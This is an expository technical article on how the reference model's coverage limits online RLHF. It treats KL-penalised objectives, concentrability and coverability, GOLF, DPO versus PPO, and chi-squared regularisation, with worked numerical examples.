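# Coverage of the reference policy as a limit on online RLHF

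## What online RLHF optimises, and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. It starts with a model that already writes fluent text and raises the probability of the kinds of response that people prefer. Researchers use "coverage" to mean how much probability the starting model already gives to good responses. Coverage matters because the algorithm can only learn from responses that have been produced, and in most RLHF the starting model or a descendant of it produces them. A good response that the starting model almost never writes may therefore never be judged.

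Most RLHF also penalises the trained model for moving away from the starting model. Low coverage therefore has a second effect, because the penalty discourages responses that the starting model rarely writes, even after training has produced evidence that people like them.

### Policies, responses and preferences

A language model reads a prompt x and writes a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes at that step. The model therefore gives every possible response a probability, π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy. Some theorists treat the response as a series of token choices, as in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024). Others treat it as a single choice among all possible responses, as in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary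 for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025). For text, the two views are statistically equivalent because the model's next input is always the text so far plus the token it chose, with no further randomness.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known version of the protocol. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, a model pretrained on internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine model-written responses on about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. The last step used no new human labels. The fine-tuned model wrote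 responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores.

A ranking breaks up into pairs (nine ranked responses make 36 of them), and the theory of RLHF mostly deals in pairs. To connect a pairwise choice to a numerical reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model:

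P(y preferred to y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))]

Here r(x, y) is the reward, a single number for how good response y is to prompt x. The probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better response is chosen about 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and about 95% if it is 3. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. This matters for coverage because a comparison between two mediocre responses shows which is better, but not that both are mediocre.

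The Bradley-Terry formula is an idealisation that assumes all judgments reflect a single scale of quality and all disagreement is chance. The labellers in Ouyang et al. agreed only about 73% of the time, and some of their disagreement may have reflected real differences in taste. Not all of the theory needs these assumptions, since *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains results both for Bradley-Terry and for a more general model of preferences.

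### The penalised objective

Given a reward, the training algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over the responses that π itself writes. In the second term π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of some earlier model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. It is normally also the base model, meaning the model from which reinforcement learning starts, though developers can separate the two. The penalty weight β is a positive number that they choose. (Some theoretical papers write 1/η in its place.) KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

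KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], averaged over responses drawn from π

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, and a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the same reason. A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so it will score some bad responses highly, and an algorithm that maximises the score without a penalty tends to find them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as a price on movement away from the reference distribution, which is a good comparison if one considers which movements are penalised heavily.

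The divergence above is the reverse KL, which averages over what the trained model writes. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten responses and training leaves the policy writing only one of them. The divergence is then log 10, or about 2.3. If the policy instead always writes a response to which the reference model gave a probability of one in a million, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. The reverse KL therefore penalises narrowing down to a few familiar responses much less than taking up an unfamiliar one. The forward KL swaps the two distributions, so it averages over what the reference model writes and penalises the policy for neglecting any of it. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) tests a training method with the forward version, but the standard RLHF objective uses the reverse one. The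 policy that maximises the standard objective has a closed form, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward.

### Offline and online learning

In offline preference learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, a person marks the better one, and the algorithm must find a good policy from the marked pairs. In each round of online learning, the current policy writes responses to a new prompt, a person or another model judges them, and the algorithm adds the judged pair to the dataset and updates the policy. An online learner can thus get feedback on responses that the reference model would seldom write, provided the policy has already become more likely to produce them.

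Here, online learning means that new judgments, not just new responses, arrive during training. In the PPO step of Ouyang and colleagues, the model keeps generating new responses, but a fixed reward model scores them, and the human judgments behind that reward model have already been collected. The team did collect some more comparisons on the latest policy, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also combines new responses with a fixed set of preference pairs, using the new responses only to estimate the KL penalty.

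Theorists grade a learning algorithm by its shortfall, the difference between the highest achievable J_β and the J_β of the policy it has found. Sample complexity is the number of samples, here usually judgments, that the algorithm needs to bring the shortfall below some tolerance ε. Regret is the shortfall added up over all T rounds of online learning, so it also counts the poor policies used along the way. (Foster and colleagues use "regret" for the final shortfall alone.) *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a regret of order log T online and a sample complexity of order 1/ε offline. At these rates, running ten times as many rounds adds only a fixed amount to the bound on total regret, and halving ε doubles the number of judgments. Both rates leave out constants, which can be very large.

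These measures use the penalised objective, so an algorithm can reach a shortfall of zero and still produce a mediocre model if β is so large that the best penalised policy hardly differs from the reference. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small β for this reason. When β is small, the policy can move further from the reference, and a guarantee about J_β translates into one about the reward itself.

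### Density ratios and coverage

The density ratio is the probability that one policy gives to a response divided by the probability that another gives to it, for instance π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it can be small even when the ratio is very large for some responses. For example, if a policy gives a probability of one in a thousand to a response that has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model, the density ratio is a billion, but the response adds only about 0.02 to the divergence. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* makes the general point that a cap on the reverse KL does not guarantee a bounded density ratio.

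Suppose the only very good response to some prompt has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. It takes a million draws from that model, on average, to see this response. After a million draws there is still a 37% chance that it has not appeared, and being 95% sure of seeing it takes about three million. If a trained model wrote this response half the time, the density ratio of the trained model to the reference model on this response would be 500,000.

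The coverage coefficient, C_ref, is the largest density ratio between the optimal penalised policy and the reference model, over all prompts and responses. Foster and colleagues interpret it informally as the number of responses one must draw from the reference model to get a high reward by chance. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prefer an average, the response coverage C_base. For each prompt, they divide one by the base model's total probability of writing any optimal response, then average the results over prompts. They use the total because a long answer can be worded in countless ways, each improbable on its own. For both measures, lower values mean better coverage.

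C_base is an average over prompts, so a few that the base model rarely answers optimally can dominate it. If the base model answers 99 prompts out of 100 optimally half the time and the remaining one only once in a million draws, C_base is about 10,000, although most users would never notice a problem. C_base also applies to best-of-N sampling, which requires no training and keeps the highest-reward response out of N drawn from the base model. Huang and colleagues note that the chance of missing an optimal response this way is at most C_base / N.

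### What the objective permits, and what learning costs

Claims that RLHF "cannot go beyond the base model" often confuse three questions. The example of the one-in-a-million response helps distinguish them.

- **What does the penalised objective permit?** This concerns only where the optimum lies, as if the true reward were already known. Say that the rare response has a reward 1 higher than everything else. A policy that always writes it incurs a penalty of 13.8β. At β = 0.01 that is about 0.14, well worth paying for a gain of 1. At β = 0.1 it is 1.38, and always writing the response would be a loss.
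- **What is the label cost?** This is the number of judgments that the algorithm asks of the feedback source. If somebody places the rare response next to an ordinary one, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks it 73% of the time. A few dozen such comparisons would be enough to establish that it is better.
- **What is the sampling cost?** This is the number of responses that the algorithm draws from a model. Finding the rare response by drawing from the reference model takes about a million draws, however cheap the labels are.

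Foster and colleagues distinguish the last two formally by counting queries to the feedback source separately from queries to the model. In the simplest online methods the two counts are the same, because the current policy generates a pair of responses and the feedback source judges both, so every draw uses a label. In this passive exploration, the algorithm samples from the current model without seeking out responses whose value is uncertain. Someone who studies only such methods will find that poor coverage increases the number of labels needed, and may conclude that this is unavoidable.

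Foster and colleagues show that, for a simple class of models, the number of labels needed can stay moderate when coverage is poor. The number of responses that must be sampled cannot, at least for an algorithm that does not get a sizeable fraction of all possible responses judged. The two numbers can also differ in practice, because a team that has trained a reward model can use it to score a million further responses without asking a person anything. The team then has to trust the reward model on responses unlike those that people judged.

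### Evidence from automatically checked answers

Much of the recent experimental work on coverage uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rather than human preferences. In RLVR, a program replaces the learned reward model (*CLIPO*, 2026). Unit tests check code, an equivalence checker compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. The field adopted the penalised objective from RLHF, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, and many practitioners then dropped the penalty.

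*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argued that the KL penalty is unnecessary when training a model to produce long chains of reasoning, because such a model can move far from its starting distribution, whereas RLHF aims to adjust behaviour without straying far from the initial model. By the end of that year, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, described removing the KL term as "a common practice". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the useful strength of the penalty differs between domains, and that for mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

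This limits what the experiments can show about RLHF. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), probably the most discussed of them, compares trained models with their base models, but its main training runs omit the KL term. If one of these trained models fails to surpass its base model, the penalty cannot be the cause. The explanation must lie in which responses the algorithm sampled and what it did with them. Such results are therefore evidence about how much sampling the algorithm needs, and almost no evidence about what the penalised objective permits. The paper also reports one small comparison with a penalty weight of 0.001. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was much lower than without the penalty. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the penalty simply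 preserved the base model's range, though a single setting is weak evidence.

The kind of feedback differs too. Huang and colleagues point out that a basic policy-gradient algorithm learns nothing from a prompt when rewards are only right or wrong and every sampled answer is wrong. A preference pair nearly always provides some signal, since one of two flawed responses is usually a little better, and an algorithm may be able to reach a good response by way of tolerable ones. In this respect, the experiments with checked answers probably overstate how much poor coverage hurts preference learning. They understate it in other respects, because a checker gives exact verdicts at almost no cost, while human labels are noisy and expensive, and RLHF usually keeps the penalty that these experiments drop.

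## From offline to online learning: concentrability and coverability up to 2022

The idea of coverage is older than RLHF. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces it to offline reinforcement learning, where theorists wanted to know how large a fixed dataset must be for an algorithm to find a good policy. Theorists later extended the idea to online learning and then to preferences. The work up to 2022 mostly dealt with numerical rewards rather than comparisons, and its objective was expected reward with no KL penalty, so it needed no reference model.

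### Why a fixed dataset must cover the policies under comparison

In the general setting, a learner goes through episodes of H steps. At each step it is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. For a language model that chooses token by token, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. If the whole response counts as one action, H is 1 and the state is the prompt. Here d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s, a) is the probability of the same pair in the dataset.

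An algorithm that fits the dataset well has a small average error under μ. To judge a policy, however, it needs a small error on the states and actions that the policy visits. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, connect the two with a short inequality:

average squared error under d^π ≤ (largest value of d^π / μ) × average squared error under μ

This holds because moving from μ to d^π multiplies the weight of each state-action pair by its density ratio, so the average squared error grows by at most a factor of the largest ratio. If the average squared error is 0.01 on the data and the largest ratio is 50, the error under the policy could be as high as 0.5. If the policy takes an action that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

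Concentrability is the worst such ratio over a whole set of policies:

C_conc(μ) = max of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a), over all policies π in Π, all steps h and all pairs (s, a)

Π is the policy class, the set of policies from which the learner may choose. The condition has long been standard in offline theory, and *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites uses of it going back to 2003. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that concentrability depends on the data distribution, the environment and the policy class, so it is not a property of the dataset alone.

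Suppose the learner also has a set F of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the total future reward from a given state and action. With n data points, Jiang and Xie bound the shortfall by a quantity proportional to √(C_conc · log(|F||Π|) / n), under some assumptions about F. Doubling the concentrability therefore doubles the data needed for the same guarantee. The number of states does not appear in the bound, which matters for text because the number of possible states is very large.

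The reason to require coverage of every policy in the class, including the bad ones, is that a bad policy with little data can look good by luck. Suppose people have judged one response 10,000 times and approved of it 70% of the time. Another 100 responses have only two judgments each, and people would approve of each of these responses 20% of the time. Each has a 4% chance of getting two approvals, so the chance that at least one does is about 98%. If one does, an algorithm that picks the response with the highest observed average will pick a bad one.

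### Covering one good policy

The remedy is pessimism, which means picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward very probably exceeds, instead of the option with the highest estimate. In the example, the well-tested response has a lower bound of about 0.68, while each of the others has only two judgments, too few to put its lower bound above zero. The algorithm therefore picks the well-tested response.

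Jiang and Xie show why this needs so much less coverage. The chosen option's true reward is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best option. The algorithm therefore loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best option, and uncertainty about the other options does not add to this loss. In problems with several steps, the learner usually cannot compute the density ratios it would need for such bounds. It can instead keep every value function that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and score each policy by the lowest value any of them predicts.

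With pessimism, the guarantee depends on the largest density ratio of a single policy instead of C_conc. If that policy is the optimal one, this ratio is the single-policy concentrability. If the data do not cover the optimal policy, the guarantee still holds against any policy they do cover. For a dataset sampled from the reference model, the single-policy coefficient of the optimal penalised policy is C_ref. C_ref is therefore the natural measure of difficulty for offline preference learning, and an offline learner can do well even when the reference model covers most other policies poorly.

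### Coverability

Online, the learner collects its own data, so it isn't obvious that coverage should matter. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked what follows if a data distribution with good coverage exists but the learner does not know it. They defined coverability as the best concentrability that any distribution could give:

C_cov = min over all distributions μ of C_conc(μ)

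Someone who knew the environment perfectly could work out the best μ, but the learner doesn't have it.

Xie and colleagues prove that C_cov can be computed by finding the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches each state-action pair, summing these probabilities over all pairs at each step, and taking the largest of the H sums. If we plot each policy's distribution at a given step as a curve, the sum for that step is the area under all the curves, counting overlaps once. A class with a single policy has a coverability of 1, and adding policies raises it only to the extent that they reach some state-action pairs with higher probability than the existing policies do.

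Suppose there is one prompt with a million possible responses, and the class contains ten policies. Each policy always produces one particular response, which is different for each policy. These ten responses contribute 1 each to the sum and the other 999,990 contribute nothing, so C_cov is 10. The best data distribution gives each of the ten responses a probability of one in ten.

Suppose the data come from a distribution that is uniform over all million responses. Each of the ten responses then has a probability of one in a million, so C_conc is 1,000,000. If the data instead come from a reference model that often writes nine of the ten responses but gives the tenth a probability of one in a billion, C_conc is at least a billion, and so is the single-policy coefficient if the tenth response is the best. Coverability is 10 in both cases, and it would stay at 10 even if we made the class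 infinite by adding every mixture of the ten policies.

Coverability can be low even when the class uses many actions, provided that the policies differ only in states they rarely reach. In one construction from Xie and colleagues, the learner reaches a particular state with a probability of, say, 0.001 and has 1,000 actions to choose from there. All policies in the class act identically everywhere else. The rare state contributes 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 to the sum and everything else contributes 0.999, so C_cov is just under 2. In a video game, coverability depends on the number of underlying game states, which is much smaller than the number of possible screens. Random detail that the player cannot influence does not raise it.

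These examples show that coverability belongs to the problem and the policy class, and not to the reference model. Replacing the reference model with a worse one, while keeping the same class, leaves it unchanged. There is a relation in one direction, since the concentrability of any distribution is an upper limit on C_cov. A reference model that covers the whole class well is therefore proof that coverability is low, but a reference model with poor coverage proves nothing either way. (If someone defines the class as the policies close to the reference model, then of course the reference model matters again, through the class.)

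The choice of policy class matters for text. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state, with a class containing one policy for every path. Concentrability is then at least the number of paths for any data distribution. Text generation is such a tree. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token responses, so coverability over all possible policies gives no useful guarantee. Coverability can be low for language models only if the policy class is much more limited, and the 2022 theory doesn't establish whether it is.

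### How GOLF explores

Xie and colleagues gave a new analysis of GOLF, an algorithm that Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi had published in 2021. GOLF starts with the whole set F of candidate value functions. Each candidate defines a policy that always takes the action with the highest predicted value, and Π is the set of these policies. Each round goes as follows.

1. Among the surviving candidates, choose the one that predicts the highest total reward from the starting state.
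2. Run the corresponding policy for one episode.
3. Add the states, actions and rewards of the episode to the data.
4. Recompute the set of survivors, keeping the candidates that fit the data nearly as well as possible at every step.

The test of fit uses the fact that the true value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. A candidate's Bellman error is the amount by which it violates this equation. GOLF sums the squared violations in the data and subtracts the smallest total that any function in F could achieve for the same targets, because some of the discrepancy is due to chance. It then allows a tolerance of order log(TH|F|/δ), which ensures that the true value function remains a candidate through all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

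This is active exploration, and it is nearly the opposite of the pessimistic method. Both keep the value functions that fit the data, but the pessimistic method acts on the lowest prediction and GOLF acts on the highest. As long as the true value function remains among them, the highest prediction is at least as high as the reward of the optimal policy. So if GOLF's policy earns much less than the optimum, it also earns much less than predicted, and the value function that made the prediction must have large Bellman errors in the states the policy visits. The new data are then evidence against that value function.

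### The regret bound, and why surprises run out

If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, the regret of GOLF over T rounds is, with high probability, at most of order

H · √(C_cov · T · log|F|)

with further logarithmic factors left out. The average regret per round falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The number of rounds needed for a given average is proportional to C_cov, and a coverability of a million instead of ten means a guarantee that needs 100,000 times as many. Neither the number of states nor any property of a reference model appears. For problems with a single choice per episode and no restriction on the class, C_cov is the number of actions, and Xie and colleagues note that the bound is then the best possible up to logarithms.

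Intuitively, a policy class with low coverability can take the learner somewhere new only a limited number of times. GOLF loses a lot in a round only if the policy goes somewhere that earlier policies rarely went, because elsewhere the candidate's errors would already have shown up in the data. In the ten-response example, this can happen at most ten times, because by then every response in the class has been tried.

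The proof makes this precise by giving each state-action pair a burn-in phase, which lasts until the probabilities that past policies gave to the pair add up to C_cov times its probability under the best distribution μ. Since the probabilities under μ sum to 1, the losses from all burn-in phases total at most 2·C_cov per step of the episode, no matter how many pairs there are. Some pairs never leave this phase, but they are visited too rarely to matter. Once a pair has left it, the data contain enough visits to limit the errors there, which produces the √T.

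GOLF does not search for the best μ, which Xie and colleagues call "somewhat surprising". Other methods do search for a good distribution. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) studies problems in which a small number d of hidden factors governs the transitions. In these problems, a distribution with a concentrability of d always exists. Finding it is a "chicken-and-egg" problem because the estimates require exploratory data, so the paper's algorithm builds up the distribution one step of the episode at a time.

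The guarantee depends on an assumption called completeness. If we take any candidate in F and compute, for every state and action, the reward plus the candidate's best value in the next state, the result must also be in F. This is stronger than requiring F to contain the true value function, and Xie and colleagues left open whether the weaker requirement would be enough. It is not enough offline, where Jiang and Xie report that even with good coverage and a class containing the right value function, it can be impossible to estimate a policy's value with a reasonable amount of data. Completeness is less demanding for language models when the whole response counts as a single action, because there is no next state and F only has to contain the true reward function.

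Computation is a more serious obstacle. The theorem measures efficiency in episodes, not computation. Each round of GOLF starts with a search over all surviving candidates, and no one knows how to do this search both efficiently and exactly with neural networks. GOLF can also switch from one round to the next to a policy unlike any it has run before. An RLHF algorithm that explores passively cannot do this, however low the coverability is.

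### Why covering one policy is not enough online

A pessimistic offline learner needs coverage of only one good policy. Xie and colleagues show that the existence of a distribution covering one good policy is not enough for an online learner. The optimal policy always generates such a distribution, with a single-policy coefficient of 1, so the condition holds for every problem, including those that no algorithm can solve in a reasonable time.

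In a binary tree where the learner goes left or right 20 times, there are 1,048,576 possible paths, and exactly one earns a reward of 1. A dataset recorded along that path makes the offline problem trivial. An online learner with no information about the path can only try paths, and its chance of finding the reward within 100,000 episodes is less than 10%. So single-policy coverage is useful when the learner can draw from the covering distribution. A low C_ref helps an RLHF algorithm because the developer has the reference model and can sample from it.

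Xie and colleagues also tried a less drastic weakening, which again works offline. The data need not cover every state, but if a candidate value function has large squared Bellman errors under some policy in the class, it must also have fairly large ones under μ. In the tree, with a suitable set of candidates, the path to the reward meets this condition with a coefficient of at most H, because every wrong candidate has a Bellman error somewhere along it. Yet any online algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy still needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. Xie and colleagues caution that their condition requires coverage only on average over the steps of an episode, and they do not know whether imposing it at every step would be enough.

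## How far the KL penalty lets the optimal policy move

In the theory up to 2022, the objective had no KL penalty, so the best policy could be any policy in the class. With the penalty, a short formula gives the best policy in terms of the reference model and the reward. The formula also limits how much more likely a response can be under the best policy than under the reference model.

### The optimal policy in closed form

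For a prompt x, the policy that maximises J_β is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses from the reference model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, and for a single prompt we get

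J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximiser. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from π*. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves the same identity for multi-step problems with random transitions.

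Now suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β), and so does Z, which is an average of such values. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(R/β)

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* contains the case R = 1 as a lemma. The lemma also holds for more general preferences, where the best policy is the equilibrium of a game between two policies. The optimal policy gives zero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference model, so it is always somewhat random. Without the penalty, the best policy can give the same response every time, and its density ratio has no limit.

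Probabilities of exactly zero seldom matter in practice, because a language model computes its token probabilities with the softmax function, whose outputs are always positive. The bound depends only on the ratio R/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β therefore aren't comparable between projects that scale their rewards differently.

### A response with a probability of one in a million

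Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference model writes the good one with probability p. The closed form becomes

π*(good response) = p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the good response by exp(1/β). If the reference policy's probability p of producing the good response is one in a million, then at β = 0.1 the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the optimal policy produces the good response about 2% of the time. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million and the probability is 99.8%.

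The probability passes one half when β falls below about R/ln(1/p), which is 0.072 here. At that β, the penalty for always writing the response, 13.8β, equals its reward of 1. The threshold falls slowly as the response gets rarer, from 0.145 at a probability of one in a thousand to 0.036 at one in a trillion. A fairly modest reduction in β can therefore make even a very rare response worth writing.

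The density ratio is at most exp(R/β), so the coverage coefficient C_ref is too. The reference model therefore covers the optimal penalised policy whatever the reward is, but the bound is only strong when β is large enough to keep that policy close to the reference model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, C_ref is at most 22,000, but the optimal policy rarely generates the one-in-a-million response. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy nearly always generates it, and C_ref is about a million. At β = 0.01, the bound is about 10^43, far too large to give a useful guarantee on the number of samples.

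A developer might hope to improve coverage by using several reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution when the objective penalises a weighted average of the KL divergences. The closed form stays the same, except that a weighted geometric mean of the reference models, rescaled to sum to 1, replaces π_ref. If one model gives a response a probability of one in a hundred and another gives it one in a million, their equally weighted geometric mean is one in ten thousand before rescaling. The first model helps, but much less than it would in an ordinary average, which would be about one in two hundred.

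### Coverage conditions for the penalised objective

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, added the KL penalty to the theory of RLHF. Most earlier theory maximised reward alone, which they argued does not match what developers want. A model that maximised only a safety reward, for example, could refuse every request. They also noted that the usual offline methods need data covering the whole space of prompts and responses, which is hardly possible for text. They instead use pessimism when the data are fixed and collect new judgments when people are available to give them. Their proofs mainly treat rewards that are linear in known features of the prompt and response, so judgments of common responses can inform estimates for rare ones.

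Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023 and now one of the usual offline methods, uses the closed form in reverse, to express the reward in terms of the policy. Z cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the difference depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the reference model. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy to a fixed set of preference pairs. It needs neither a reward model nor new responses. Several researchers described it as equivalent to training a reward model and then running PPO.

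Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that PPO and DPO differ when coverage is incomplete. They call PPO "online" because the current policy keeps generating responses, although the human judgments are fixed. Their bound for DPO requires global coverage, which means that no policy has a density ratio to the reference model above some constant C_glo. In effect, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. If it does, DPO's shortfall is at most of order C_glo · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied rewards on the reference model's responses.

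Their counterexample shows what happens otherwise. There are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the third zero probability. Suppose DPO fits almost perfectly, so that the implied rewards of the first two are each just 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, each of their probabilities is then too small by a factor of exp(−0.1). The missing 9.5% goes to the third response, and the KL divergence is infinite because the reference probability of that response is exactly zero. If it were one in a million, the shift would add only about 0.11 to the penalty. The probability would still move to the third response, because DPO applies the penalty only through the responses in the dataset.

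PPO applies the penalty to responses that the policy writes. Suppose the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′. The reference model has no penalty, and the trained policy must do at least as well on the learned objective. Its penalty therefore can't exceed the largest possible gain in reward, 2R′, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues conclude that PPO only needs the reference model to cover policies within this distance, which form a KL ball. The shortfall is then at most of order C_KL · √ε, where C_KL is the largest density ratio of any policy in the ball.

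Song and colleagues acknowledge that C_KL can be very large. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 can give 1% probability to a response whose density ratio is about exp(100). If the ball contains every policy within the distance, the condition is hardly weaker than global coverage. Suppose the reference model made all of the roughly 10^47 ten-token responses equally likely. A policy that writes one of them 18% of the time and otherwise copies the reference model has a KL divergence of less than 20, yet its density ratio for that response is more than 10^46. The closed form gives a much tighter limit. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the ball also has a radius of 20, but the exact optimum for the learned reward can't have a density ratio above exp(20), or about 485 million. PPO is therefore safer mainly because its target policy reweights the reference model by a bounded reward, and much less because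 that policy lies in a KL ball.

Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current policy. On a Reddit summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5%, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a model half that size, the share rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, with a standard deviation of over two points across three runs. The results fit the argument that DPO leaves the penalty partly unenforced. They are weaker evidence about coverage, because the experiments changed the penalty but not the data.

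### Why the KL penalty does not prevent over-optimisation

The closed form gives the best policy for a given reward, but in practice the algorithm has only an estimate of that reward. The bound also allows it to multiply the probability of an overrated response by as much as exp(R/β). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is therefore too weak to prevent over-optimisation, and that an algorithm with a different penalty can learn a better policy from the same data.

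The argument starts from how errors grow when one moves from the reference model to another policy. A reward model fitted to the reference model's responses has a small average squared error on those responses. By a standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz), its average error under a policy π is at most the square root of that squared error multiplied by the square root of

C^π = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over responses drawn from π

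This average density ratio equals the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, up to a constant factor and shift. It is much more sensitive to large ratios than the KL divergence is. The response whose probability rose from one in a trillion to one in a thousand added only about 0.02 to the KL divergence, but it adds a million to C^π.

Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Their algorithm, χPO, differs from DPO only in replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the density ratio. The density ratio of the resulting optimum is at most of order 1 + R/β instead of exp(R/β). To compete with a policy π, χPO needs on the order of C^π/ε² preference pairs, multiplied by factors that depend on the policy class and the range of rewards. As with pessimism, this guarantee depends on the coverage of one good policy, but χPO doesn't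 need explicit confidence bounds. However, getting the best rate requires choosing β according to C^π, which is unknown in practice.

The one-in-a-million example shows the drawback of this protection. The table also includes the forward KL penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives its solution.

| Penalty | Optimal probability at β = 0.1 | Optimal probability at β = 0.05 | β at which it reaches one half |
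|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 90% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Reverse KL (standard RLHF) | 2% | 99.8% | 0.072 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 0.0009% | 0.0018% | 0.000002 |

The forward KL penalises the policy for giving low probability to the reference model's usual responses, so it hardly matters how rare the good response is under the reference model. With the chi-squared penalty, the good response remains very rare at any ordinary value of β. This is sensible offline, because a dataset that almost never contains the response can't show that it is good. But if people can judge new responses during training, the penalty could keep the policy from ever producing the good response, so they would never get to judge it.

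Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses and n preference pairs. The reference model produces a mediocre response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth response is common and also has reward 0. For n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner then has no data to distinguish the two and may favour the wrong one. If it does, the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.05 produces the rare response with reward 0 96% of the time, and its average reward is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference model. The corresponding χPO policy produces that response at most about 2% of the time.

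A larger β would have avoided most of this damage. At β = 0.12, the KL-penalised policy would write the mediocre response about 93% of the time, so the example alone does not show that every β fails. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, a popular fix, fails in the four-response example.

### When plain estimates fail: results from 2026

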